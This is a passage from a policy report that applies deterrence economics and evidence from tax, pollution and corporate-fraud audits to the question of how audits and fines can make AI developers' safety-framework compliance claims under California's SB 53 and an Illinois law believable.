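- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover proper measurements.
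- Independent technicians repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the technicians'.

Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, which cut the rate from 29% to about 6%. Some audit firms worked in both systems at once, and the same firm reported more honestly in the new one, so better auditors don't explain the change. The plants also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, made most of the reductions.

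The regulator introduced all four changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues do have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped.

Auditors in Gujarat wouldn't report pollution that they could easily have measured. An AI auditor might be willing to report a false claim but unable to find it, and paying auditors differently wouldn't solve that. A technician can check a pollution audit by returning to the factory two weeks later and taking another sample. A second AI auditor couldn't observe a past test, but could read the same logs if someone had kept them.

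Auditors need to be deterred too. If an auditor expects to earn $3 million in profit by keeping a client, and reporting a false claim raises its chance of losing that client by 50 percentage points, reporting costs it $1.5 million on average. If somebody rechecks 20% of audits and always notices a suppressed finding, the penalty for suppressing one has to be at least $7.5 million to deter the auditor. Losing the right to audit any frontier developer might cost it that much, but the Illinois Act doesn't provide for rechecks.

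Competition between auditors could make this worse. If nine auditors would each find the lie 30% of the time and a tenth would find it 5% of the time, a developer that plans to lie will hire the tenth. The fine would have to be $800 million to deter it. If auditors were assigned at random, the chance of detection would average 27.5%, and a fine of about $145 million would be enough. Adding strict auditors to the market doesn't help when the developer chooses, because it can still hire the lenient one.

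Credit ratings provide some evidence of this. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia, who compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. Investors paid one agency, and the rated companies paid the other. The ratings differed more when the second agency plausibly had more business at stake.

Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors who compete for developers' contracts may "rubber stamp" their claims, and that evaluators may avoid damaging findings to keep their access to future models. They suggest that insurers, a fund run by a regulator or an industry levy could pay for audits instead, but they don't recommend any of these because the evidence is so limited. Illinois will charge large developers for the cost of administering its Act, and it could collect audit fees the same way and assign the auditors itself.

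### California's plans for auditors

California has begun by regulating the auditors. In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. According to California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), the state will certify verification organisations that have enough technical expertise to review models objectively.

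As the state describes them, these laws govern who audits and how, but don't add a requirement to SB 53 that developers hire an auditor. They could still raise d by keeping out incompetent auditors. If the state can also remove auditors from the registry for hiding findings, auditors will have more to lose by hiding them to please a client.

California may make audits mandatory. The Governor's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (18 November 2026) recommends independent safety testing and verification during a model's training, development and deployment. It also proposes that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and have the power to order an emergency shutdown and to cap the use of AI to design its own successors. The baseline standards could matter as much for audits as the verification requirement, because developers couldn't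 make them too vague to check.

These recommendations are not yet law. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January.

### When an audit accuses an honest developer

Auditors can also report that a true claim is false. To an auditor, an honest developer that has lost its logs looks much like one that never ran the test. A vague promise can lead an auditor to expect a test that the developer never meant to run. Brundage and colleagues note that results can change substantially with small differences in the test setup, the model version or even the time at which evaluators send their requests. An auditor who reruns a test in June and gets a different score from the one reported in March might wrongly suspect that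 the developer made up the March score.

Such false alarms weaken deterrence just as mistaken penalties do. If f is the chance of a false alarm, and courts are equally likely to penalise correct and mistaken findings, the required fine depends on d − f instead of d. With d at 0.3, s at 0.5 and f at 0.05, the fine needed in the running example rises from $133 million to $160 million.

An auditor can therefore find more lies yet deter fewer. Suppose auditors become more suspicious, which raises d to 0.5 but also f to 0.3. The fine would have to increase to $200 million to deter lying, because telling the truth now does less to reduce a company's chance of being fined.

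When most developers are honest, even a careful auditor will make many false accusations. If five out of 100 claims are false, and an auditor checks them all, detecting 80% of the false claims (d = 0.8) and wrongly flagging 5% of the true ones (f = 0.05), the auditor will catch four false claims and accuse about five honest developers. If a regulator fined every accused developer, more than half of those fined would be honest.

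The state could reduce wrongful fines by having a second auditor confirm each finding before it imposes a fine. If the two auditors make independent mistakes, the chance of wrongly finding an honest claim false (f) falls from 5% to 0.25%, while the chance of catching a false claim (d) falls only from 80% to 64%. The fine needed to deter a lie worth $20 million to the developer rises from $53 million to $63 million, but an honest developer's average loss per claim falls from $1.3 million to less than $80,000. Confirmation helps less when the promise is ambiguous, since both auditors may misread it in the same way.

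Developers should also be able to answer an accusation. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving companies a structured opportunity to correct factual errors, with safeguards against undue influence on the conclusions. An honest developer accused of making a false process claim can often clear itself by producing the right log, while a dishonest one would have to forge it. A right of reply should therefore prevent more false alarms than correct findings, as long as the auditor copies the existing logs before revealing what it suspects. In Illinois, however, the developer may forbid the auditor to make copies.

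## When does a ban on false statements make safety claims believable?

Suppose the developer in the running example writes in its system card, "We followed our safety framework." Readers can't see inside the company, so if a developer that skipped its tests would write the same sentence, they learn nothing from it. A ban on false statements helps only if a liar expects to lose at least as much in penalties as it gains from being believed. SB 53's fines are large enough to deter lies that gain a developer little, but far too small to deter valuable ones. Developers can also reduce their legal risk without becoming safer by promising less, saying less or not checking whether they kept their promises.

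### Claims that cost nothing

Economists call a statement cheap talk if lying carries no penalty and takes no more effort than telling the truth. Cheap talk can still be informative. For example, two friends who want to meet have no reason to lie about which café they are in. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, full honesty is possible when the speaker and the listener want the same thing, but the listener learns nothing useful when their interests are directly opposed.

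Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied the cases in between. A speaker knows a number, such as how thoroughly a developer tested its model on a scale from 0 to 100, and a listener reacts to what the speaker says. They proved that the speaker will reveal only a range that contains the number, and can convey more when the two sides' interests are closer. In their best-known example, every score is equally likely. A developer that wants readers to overrate it by 10 points can then credibly tell them only whether its score is above or below 30. If it wants them to overrate it by 25 points or more, it can't credibly tell them anything.

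Nearly every developer wants the public to think it followed its framework, whether or not it did. So without a penalty for lying, developers that complied and developers that didn't will make the same claim.

### Compliant and non-compliant developers

Suppose that 70 out of 100 developers followed their frameworks and that all 70 say so. The other 30 can lie or admit that they didn't comply. If h is the share of developers that complied and m is the share of non-compliant developers that lie, the chance that a claim of compliance is true is

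h / (h + (1 − h) × m)

| Non-compliant developers that lie | Developers claiming compliance | Chance that a claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 100 | 70% |
| 15 | 85 | 82% |
| 6 (one in five) | 76 | 92% |
| None | 70 | 100% |

Readers thought there was a 70% chance of compliance before the announcement. If every non-compliant developer lies, the announcement should not change that estimate, but if only one in five lies, readers can be 92% confident.

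A non-compliant developer will lie if it gains more than the average penalty, which is the probability of punishment, p, times the fine, F. If all 30 non-compliant developers would gain $20 million from lying and p is 0.15, the claim becomes fully believable once the fine reaches about $133 million. SB 53 caps the fine at $1 million, so the average penalty is at most $150,000. Unless the developers fear something other than the fine, all 30 lie and readers learn nothing from the claim.

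In practice, developers would gain different amounts. An average penalty of $20 million would produce the 92% figure if one in five non-compliant developers stood to gain more than that and the rest less.

A lie is also worth less when readers are sceptical. Suppose the $20 million gain assumes complete trust and falls in proportion to readers' confidence. At 70% confidence, a lie is worth $14 million, so fines begin to deter lying at about $93 million. With a fine of $120 million, the average penalty is $18 million, and readers' confidence settles at 90%, with about a quarter of the non-compliant developers lying. If fewer lied, readers would trust the claims more and lying would become profitable again. Any fine below about $93 million leaves confidence at 70%, so a legislature could raise SB 53's cap fiftyfold without making such claims more believable.

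Even an effective ban leaves plenty of doubt when compliance is rare. If only 20 out of 100 developers complied and one in five of the other 80 falsely claimed to, only 56% of the claims would be true. But a developer that can't profitably lie may decide to run the test rather than admit that it didn't, so a large enough penalty could also increase compliance.

### Why moderate penalties lead to exaggeration

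Developers can exaggerate without fabricating a claim entirely, for example by describing a hasty test as thorough. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Kartik (2008) added a cost of lying to Crawford and Sobel's model. The cost grows with the size of the lie, and Kartik gives penalties from random audits as one possible source.

In this model, nearly everyone exaggerates, and readers know it. If developers usually add 10 points to their scores, readers subtract 10. When a developer honestly reports a score of 60, readers assume the true score is 50, so the developer has to claim 70 for them to infer 60. On average, the exaggeration deceives nobody, but developers still risk penalties for it.

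Developers near the top of the scale have little room to exaggerate. If the maximum score is 100, a developer with a score of 95 can't claim 105. Kartik showed that some of the best developers will therefore all make the highest possible claim, however large the penalty for lying, so readers can't tell them apart.

The table applies Kartik's equations to invented numbers. It assumes that every score is equally likely, that each developer wants readers to overrate its score by 100 points, and that the cost of a lie is k times the square of its size. Over most of the scale, the exaggeration is close to 100/k points.

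| Cost of lying (k) | Typical exaggeration | Developers that claim 100 | Average true score behind a claim of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 points | Those above 69 | 84 |
| 10 | 10 points | Those above 84 | 92 |
| 20 | 5 points | Those above 92 | 96 |

Doubling the cost of lying halves the exaggeration and makes the highest claim more informative. If the cost were close to zero, every developer would claim 100.

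SB 53 probably leaves room for this kind of exaggeration because it bans only *materially* false statements. Calling a reasonable test "rigorous" would rarely be material, so small exaggerations carry almost no legal risk. Readers also need to know how much to discount the claims. Kartik notes that stock analysts tend to give inflated recommendations when their employer has a business relationship with the company. Investors can compare years of past recommendations with results, but readers of system cards rarely find out how thorough a test was.

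Claims with dates and numbers leave less room to exaggerate, so regulators could ask developers to make more of them.

### Promising less

A developer can also reduce its risk of making a false claim by weakening its promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% and the highest was 34%. Most developers used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps such as pausing development. A company that says only that it "may consider" a pause doesn't break its promise if it continues development.

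In the running example, vague wording mainly lowers s, the chance that a discovered falsehood ends in a penalty. If it cut s from 0.5 to 0.1, the fine needed to deter the lie would rise from $133 million to $667 million. SB 53's ban on false statements gives developers a reason to stay vague, though it can't have caused the vagueness that study found, since the study came out in December 2025, before the law took effect.

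Other developers have shown that more precise promises are possible. A framework that combined the best existing answer to each criterion would have scored 54%. Sceptical readers could also punish vagueness by assuming a vague promise means as little as its wording allows, but many readers won't compare frameworks closely enough to do this.

A developer can also weaken a clear promise, since SB 53 requires only that it publish the change and a justification. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of seven developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments. Of the 306 existing commitments that changed materially, 75% became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. Developers also added 173 commitments, so the frameworks didn't necessarily become weaker overall.

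Readers often couldn't learn about these changes from the developer's announcement or list of changes. Zhu found that, in the eight revisions that came with such an account, 64% of material changes were not identified in it. This included 70% of weakened commitments and 52% of strengthened ones. The overall figure falls to 30% if mentioning the general kind of change counts as identifying it. For example, Google DeepMind once used a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate to illustrate its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The new version referred only to "historical rates", while the company announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

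The exact percentages are uncertain because AI models did much of the initial classification, and Zhu was the only person who reviewed it. Other models' classifications often differed on whether an account disclosed a change fully or only partly, but they agreed much more closely that most changes weakened a commitment.

A developer can publish a justification for revising its framework without listing everything it changed. Readers may then correctly believe that the developer followed its framework but not notice that the framework now requires less. Zhu recommends requiring developers to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. A marked-up copy of the old framework would also work, and Anthropic has published one for five of its seven revisions.

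Redaction can also hide the details. SB 53, like the Illinois law, lets developers redact documents to protect interests such as trade secrets and public safety. A false statement is still false when redacted, but a watchdog that can't see it can't compare it with the rest of the system card. Readers also can't assume that every redaction hides bad news, because even an honest developer has good reason to conceal instructions for making a biological weapon.

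### When silence counts as bad news

In theory, developers shouldn't be able to get around a ban on false statements by saying less about whether they complied. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller with a closed box that can hold 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are inside and can't lie, but may say nothing. If the box held three apples, the seller would do better to say so, because buyers would pay more than if the seller stayed silent. Buyers therefore conclude that a seller who says nothing has an empty box, and that one who says there are "at least six" apples has exactly six.

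CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) describes a similar argument, known as unravelling, that Paul Milgrom made in 1981. The firm with the best news reveals it. Readers then know that no silent firm has the best news, so the firm with the second-best news reveals its news too, and so on until only the worst firm has nothing to gain by speaking. If the theory is right, a ban on lying is enough to make developers reveal how well they complied, even if the law doesn't require disclosure.

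Grossman assumed that buyers could later check the seller's statements at no cost, which isn't true of most process claims. The ban therefore has to make lying unprofitable before unravelling can start. When Kartik allowed speakers to stay silent in the model with lying costs, they still preferred to exaggerate, and developers who can lie safely likewise have little reason to stay silent.

Unravelling can also fail when nobody lies. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* explains that sellers with bad news can hide among those that have no information. Suppose that 70 of 100 developers complied, but 40 never checked. Of the 60 that checked, 42 found that they had complied and announced it, while 18 found that they hadn't and kept quiet. The 40 that never checked also kept quiet, though 28 of them had complied. Readers should therefore think there is a 48%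 chance (28 out of 58) that a silent developer complied. If every developer had checked, readers would know that a silent one hadn't.

People may also be too trusting. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, tested the theory on 212 students at New York University. In each of 45 rounds, one player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or stay silent, but couldn't lie. A second player then guessed the number. The first player earned more if the guess was high, and the second earned more if it was accurate. According to the theory, the first player should reveal every number above 1, so the second should take silence to mean 1.

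Players revealed a 4 or 5 almost every time, a 3 in 89% of cases and a 2 in only 41%. When they stayed silent, their number averaged 1.58, but the guesses averaged 2.02, so players lost almost nothing by hiding a 2. Guesses remained too high throughout the experiment, although players came much closer to the theory in another experiment in which they learned the right answer after each round.

Readers of system cards don't usually get that kind of feedback. But Jin and colleagues also found that guesses improved when players saw how often others had revealed each number. A regulator could similarly publish a table showing which developers had reported each standard test. Professional buyers of AI models may also be more sceptical than students, particularly if a competitor points out a missing test result.

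A developer with good news may have reasons to stay quiet. Jin and colleagues cite a 2011 argument by Grubb that firms may hold back good news now so that silence looks less suspicious later, when the news is bad. If a developer published a strong result for one model, leaving the same test out of the next system card would raise questions. The CLS Blue Sky Blog adds that a firm may keep quiet when it doesn't know what its audience wants. Some customers might welcome extra safeguards, while others might worry that the model will refuse legitimate requests.

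Mandatory disclosure makes silence riskier. SB 53 requires large developers to publish risk summaries, and anyone can see if one is missing, as the Midas Project did with OpenAI's risk tiers.

A missing summary is easier to punish than a false one. If everyone notices an omission and half of all discovered violations end in a penalty, a $1 million fine costs a developer that publishes no summary $500,000 on average. A false summary costs $150,000 on average. A developer that skipped a test would therefore save money by lying about it rather than leaving it out. Requiring developers to publish summaries makes their claims more believable only if the penalty for lying is large enough.

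### The benefits of not checking

SB 53's good-faith exemption gives developers a reason not to check their own compliance. A developer that never checks whether it followed its framework can sincerely say that it did. If it investigates and finds a skipped test, it has to either admit the failure or lie.

In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) found a similar problem in a model of firms that can pay to learn how dangerous their products are. Under voluntary disclosure, a firm that investigates can publish good news and withhold bad news. Investigating is worth less to the firm if it must publish both, so mandatory disclosure leads firms to investigate less, and the public may end up with less information than under voluntary disclosure.

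Polinsky and Shavell point out that this problem would disappear if the government could perfectly control how much firms investigate. Real rules control this only partly. When the paper was written, American bicycle manufacturers had to test their brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not with a heavier one. SB 53 requires a developer's framework to describe the internal governance practices that ensure the developer follows it. The developer therefore has to say how it will check itself, but it can choose a weak method.

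The exemption covers only reasonable statements, which is the main protection against deliberate ignorance. A developer that asked each team to confirm compliance and believed the answers would have a better case than one that never checked, even though searching the logs would be more reliable. The law would be clearer if it specified a minimum check, such as comparing every process claim with the logs before publication. For a claim about when a test ran, the check might take an employee a few minutes.

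### Does the ban discourage candid talk about risk?

Some critics worried that SB 53 would make AI companies less willing to discuss catastrophic risk. Because the law bans "materially false or misleading" statements, lawyers may advise executives to avoid the subject in interviews and blog posts, where the law doesn't require them to say anything. The public would then lose some of its best-informed warnings about AI.

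Supporters of SB 53 can reply that it protects honest speakers and requires companies to publish the most important information anyway. Companies also had reasons to avoid frightening their customers before the law existed, so the ban may not change much.

This reply is fairly convincing for process claims. A developer that wants to say it ran a test can check the logs first, and it has to describe its risk assessments regardless. The good-faith exemption should protect it if a careful check misses something.

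The reply is weaker for predictions and personal opinions. If an executive says there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe, nobody can check the estimate against a log, and a prosecutor might ask whether it was reasonable. A court would probably treat it as an opinion, but the company might have to pay lawyers to establish that. The required reports won't replace such comments, because a summary of test results needn't mention what the company's researchers worry or disagree about.

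The $1 million cap limits how much the risk of a mistaken fine discourages honest statements. If an honest statement had a 1% chance of leading to a mistaken maximum fine, the expected cost to the company would be $10,000. That would hardly affect a system card that the company has to publish anyway, but it could deter an executive from answering frankly in an interview, since the answer may be worth less than $10,000 to the company, however useful it is to the public. With a maximum fine of $180 million, the expected cost would be $1.8 million, and many more executives would decline to answer.

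The critics' objection would therefore be much stronger if fines large enough to deter valuable lies applied to every kind of statement. A legislature could avoid most of this problem by reserving the large fines for factual claims about what a developer did, when the developer knew the claim was false or never checked it. Predictions and opinions could stay under the existing cap.

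## What has happened when audits or fines changed in other fields?

AI safety laws are too new for anyone to have measured how developers respond to audits and fines. Tax offices, pollution inspectors and securities regulators have enforced rules for decades, and researchers have measured what happened when some of them changed their methods. The threat of an audit made most taxpayers report more income, but not the richest ones. Doubling inspections of Indian factories barely reduced pollution, because the regulator rarely punished ordinary violations. About two-thirds of frauds at large American companies seem to go undetected.

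### Danish taxpayers and third-party reports

Employers, banks and other third parties report most income in Denmark to the tax authority, but most self-employment earnings appear only on the taxpayer's own return. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, tested how much this difference matters in an experiment with more than 40,000 taxpayers. Tax officers thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the rest. The next year, the authority sent letters to random members of both groups, telling some that they would certainly be audited and others that they had a 50% chance.

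The first audits found that people had hidden well under 1% of the income that third parties reported, but roughly 40% of the income that only they themselves reported. Overall evasion was low because third parties reported about 95% of all income. People who had been audited declared more self-reported income the following year. The letters also led people to declare more, and threatening a certain audit worked better than threatening a likely one. Neither the audits nor the letters affected income that third parties reported, since there was almost no evasion to deter.

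A process claim is like income that only the taxpayer reports. The Danish results therefore suggest that audits could make process claims more truthful. They also suggest that a developer's honesty about other matters is poor evidence that its process claims are honest. A developer that publishes accurate benchmark scores may do so only because anyone with an account can check them. The 40% figure doesn't apply to developers, because a developer that lies risks a scandal, unlike most taxpayers who hide some cash income.

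Kleven and colleagues also found that higher tax rates, which make evasion more profitable, increased evasion only slightly but increased legal tax avoidance much more. The equivalent of legal avoidance for AI developers is weakening their frameworks, so making lying unprofitable might mainly lead developers to promise less.

### The Minnesotans who reported less

In January 1995, Minnesota's revenue department told 1,724 randomly chosen taxpayers by letter that it would closely examine the returns they were about to file. It also threatened to look at earlier years' returns if examiners found irregularities, according to the department's own report, *The Minnesota Income Tax Compliance Experiment* (Coleman 1996).

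Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod found in *Taxpayer response to an increased probability of audit* that low- and middle-income taxpayers who received a letter paid more tax than a control group that did not. The increase was much larger among people who had business or farm income and paid estimated tax, and therefore had more opportunity to cheat. Among the rest, it was too small to distinguish from chance. These results agree well with the Danish ones.

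People with incomes above $100,000 responded differently. *The Determinants of Income Tax Compliance* (Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod, 1998), an earlier paper on the experiment, found that high earners who got the letter reported sharply less income than those who didn't. Coleman described the same group's reaction as mixed, with only a slight net effect on taxes. The size of the drop is uncertain because high incomes can vary a lot from year to year, but neither analysis found the increase that a simple deterrence model predicts.

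Blumenthal and colleagues suggest that rich taxpayers treat an audit as a negotiation. Suppose a taxpayer owes $100,000 and expects the auditor to dispute something whatever the return says. Reporting the full $100,000 leaves the taxpayer with nothing to concede. Reporting $80,000, with some arguable deductions, might lead to a settlement at $90,000. The risk that such a return might trigger an audit is normally a reason for caution, but not when an audit is already certain.

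An AI developer could respond in the same way to an audit it knows is coming. The Illinois auditor has to decide whether a company "substantially complied", and a developer that expects to argue about that may as well start by describing its own work generously. It has lawyers to defend the description and knows far more about the tests than the auditor does. The two sides would have less to negotiate if the developer's claims included dates and numbers.

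Minnesota also tried letters without threats. One told about 20,000 people that most taxpayers are honest and voluntarily pay 93% of the income tax they owe. Coleman reports that this letter modestly increased reported income and taxes paid, while a similar letter about the public services that taxes fund did not. A regulator could try a cheap equivalent with AI developers by publishing the share of audited claims that turned out to be true. But it would have to audit some claims first, and the message would backfire if the share were low.

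### More inspections in Gujarat

The Gujarat regulator whose auditors had underreported pollution also had its own inspectors. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to double the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of plants. The extra inspections were also random, so officials couldn't choose which of these plants to visit.

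Some plants that would have been slightly over the legal limit moved to slightly under it, but total pollution fell very little. This was even though the plants had working equipment to reduce pollution and the regulator could temporarily close a plant that broke the rules.

The explanation is that the regulator penalised only the worst polluters, according to *More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India*, the researchers' own account in Microeconomic Insights. The extra inspections found many more plants at one or two times the legal limit, but no additional plants at five or ten times the limit. Inspectors already visited many of the extreme polluters often. An average plant would have escaped a penalty even with daily inspections.

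In this report's notation, the regulator doubled a while s stayed close to zero for most violations, so the expected penalty for those violations also stayed close to zero. The same could easily happen with AI. If an attorney general sues only when a false claim has contributed to a disaster, a developer that lies about an ordinary skipped test has little to fear from more audits.

Duflo and colleagues then estimated what would have happened if officials had chosen where to send the extra inspectors. When officials chose, they inspected half of the plants less than once a year and might inspect the ones they expected to be dirtiest ten times. The researchers calculated that inspections targeted this way reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. That figure comes from a model fitted to the experiment, not from a direct comparison, so it is less certain than the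 finding that random inspections achieved little.

Even the targeted inspections relied on poor information, because officials estimated a plant's pollution for a whole year from a couple of visits of about half an hour each. Microeconomic Insights compares the existing system to impounding the car of one speeding driver in a hundred. It recommends continuous monitoring with milder, more certain penalties.

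### How much corporate fraud goes undetected?

*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates the number of undetected corporate frauds using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron.

Andersen audited about a fifth of large American public companies. After the Enron scandal broke in late 2001, Andersen's clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reason to look hard for hidden problems. Journalists were looking too, as were short sellers, who profit when a share price falls. Nobody had expected this scrutiny, so companies could not have improved their behavior in preparation for it.

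The researchers looked only at misconduct that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. They compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. Their figures imply that about 14% of the Andersen clients and 5% of the others were found to have made serious accounting errors that they later had to correct. If both groups misreported equally often, and the extra scrutiny exposed every case at the Andersen clients, then normal scrutiny exposes roughly a third of cases (5 in 14).

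| Type of misconduct | Cases | Share that normal scrutiny detects |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud that an auditor exposed | 21 | 29% |
| Accounting restatements | 168 | 34% |
| Securities fraud lawsuits | 63 | 47% |
| Enforcement by the Securities and Exchange Commission | 59 | 52% |

Dyck and colleagues' best estimate, from the first two rows, is 33% (95% confidence interval 24% to 45%). They use the word "fraud" loosely, because restatements can correct honest mistakes and the companies settled the lawsuits without a court finding that they had lied.

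The estimate assumes that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies and that the special scrutiny exposed every fraud among them. The researchers checked the first assumption against eight measures of misconduct for 1998 to 2000 and found no sign that Andersen's clients were more dishonest. The two groups also had similar discovery rates from 2004 to 2006, when the scrutiny had faded. The second assumption is almost certainly too strong, because about a quarter of the clients that changed audit firms kept the same audit partner, who moved with them. If the scrutiny exposed only 80% of the frauds, the normal detection rate would be just over a quarter instead of a third.

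This 33% detection rate corresponds to a × d in the running example plus any other route to discovery, such as a whistleblower. It is close to the example's 30%. With s at 0.5, deterring the $20 million lie would require a fine of about $121 million, with a range of $89 million to $167 million across the confidence interval.

For process claims, 33% is probably too high. Public companies have to hire an auditor every year and follow detailed accounting standards, and investors lose money if the accounts are wrong. Dyck and colleagues think that many cases in which a company had failed to disclose misconduct other than false accounting went undetected even under the scrutiny after Enron. Skipping a safety test is closer to that kind of misconduct than to inventing a sale. Dyck and colleagues also estimate that 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year, despite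 this scrutiny and the large reputational losses that follow exposure.

An earlier study by the same researchers, *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009), examined every reported case at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 to find out who exposed the fraud. Employees, journalists and regulators of particular industries played a large part, and detection didn't depend mainly on investors, auditors or the Securities and Exchange Commission. People were significantly more likely to come forward if they had access to inside information or stood to receive a financial reward. SB 53 protects some employees who report a violation, but it doesn't pay them. A share of a $1 million fine wouldn't make up for an engineer's lost career, so rewards would work much better with a higher cap on fines.

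### Does certainty matter more than severity?

In Becker's formula, doubling the chance of punishment and doubling the fine have the same effect on a risk-neutral offender. Research on crime suggests that real offenders respond more to the chance of being caught. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), from the US National Institute of Justice, a government research agency, calls the certainty of being caught a "vastly more powerful" deterrent than the punishment. It is based on a 2013 review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin. In *Deterrence*, Nagin refines this finding, concluding that the deterrent is the certainty of being apprehended, whatever the consequences. Tyler (2024) also ranks the likelihood of punishment first, then its speed, then its severity, but notes that people's estimates of the risk don't always affect what they do.

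Becker knew of this pattern in 1968 and pointed out that, in his model, it means offenders like taking risks. A simpler explanation is that people who don't expect to be caught give little thought to the sentence.

More recent experimental evidence is less favourable to the rule. Higher fines reduced offending in the 2026 Red Cross experiment by Friehe and colleagues, as they had in earlier laboratory inspection games. Unlike many criminals, the Red Cross participants knew the exact fine, so severity may matter more when people know the penalty. If so, it should matter more for companies, whose lawyers can look up the maximum fine.

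There is little causal evidence on whether firms respond to audits as a profit-maximiser would. The study of the Gujarat plants is one of the better sources. The regulator there relied on severe but rare penalties, and most plants ignored them. That fits Nagin's conclusion, but it fits Becker's formula equally well, because the average plant's chance of a penalty was close to zero. The study doesn't show whether the plants would have responded more to a 10% higher chance of a penalty than to a 10% larger one.

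Companies also rely on individuals to make these decisions. An executive who would lose their job as soon as a lie came out may care a lot about the chance of discovery and hardly at all about whether the company later pays $200 million or $400 million. To that extent, the rule about certainty probably applies to companies.

Most of the criminological research concerns prison sentences, which outweigh the proceeds of an ordinary theft even when they are short. It therefore can't justify a fine smaller than the gain, such as SB 53's for the $20 million lie. Once the maximum fine is well above the gain, the research supports spending on detection. If executives respond more to the chance of being caught than to the size of the fine, auditing every claim with a $133 million fine will deter them more than auditing 7.4% of claims with a $1.8 billion fine.

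### What carries over to a few AI developers

Minnesota's advisers calculated that they needed about 1,600 taxpayers to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5% increase in taxes paid. METR counted twelve AI companies with a published safety framework. No regulator could measure the average response of so few companies nearly as precisely, and one unusual company could make the average meaningless.

The small number of frontier developers also changes which results are relevant. High earners made up about 3% of Minnesota's taxpayers, so the department could treat their odd behaviour as an exception. Nearly all frontier developers, like those high earners, are rich, well advised and hard to audit, so they may not respond as the low- and middle-income majority did.

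The lesson from Gujarat about punishment applies best to AI safety claims because it depends more on arithmetic than on how factory managers think. Under SB 53's cap, auditing every claim instead of half of them would add $75,000 to the average cost of the $20 million lie.

The advantage of letting officials choose whom to inspect is less likely to carry over to AI regulation, at least at first. Gujarat's inspectors had repeatedly visited the same plants and measured the same pollutants. An AI regulator would face claims that differ from one another and change from year to year. A developer that exaggerated its biological testing may or may not be honest about how it monitors its internal models. Early on, random audits would at least help the regulator build a record to guide later inspections.

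The Danish finding about third parties should hold for AI developers too, since it is harder to lie about something that another party has already reported. The difficulty is finding a suitable third party. An outside evaluator could tell the regulator directly when it tested a model, but an evaluator that relies on the developer for access to its next model is less independent than a Danish bank. A cloud provider could report how much computing a developer used in a given week, but not what for, and a developer that owns its data centres has no such provider.

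Because AI auditing is so new, early audits might do harm. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Audits, Audit Effectiveness, and Post-audit Tax Compliance*, Kasper and Alm varied how much of participants' undeclared income an audit detected. Participants became more compliant after effective audits and less compliant after ineffective ones. Similarly, a developer whose false claim survives a superficial audit learns that lying is safer than it thought. This is a reason to begin with thorough audits of a few claims instead of quick audits of many, although a laboratory tax game is weak evidence about AI companies.

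False safety claims may also take years to surface. If the developer in the running example discounts future costs by 10% a year and would pay its fine five years after the lie, the fine has to rise from $133 million to about $215 million. It would have to be much larger if only an accident could expose the lie, since most skipped tests would have found nothing wrong. If there were a 1% chance that an incident exposed the skipped test, and half of such discoveries led to a penalty, the fine would have to be $4 billion.
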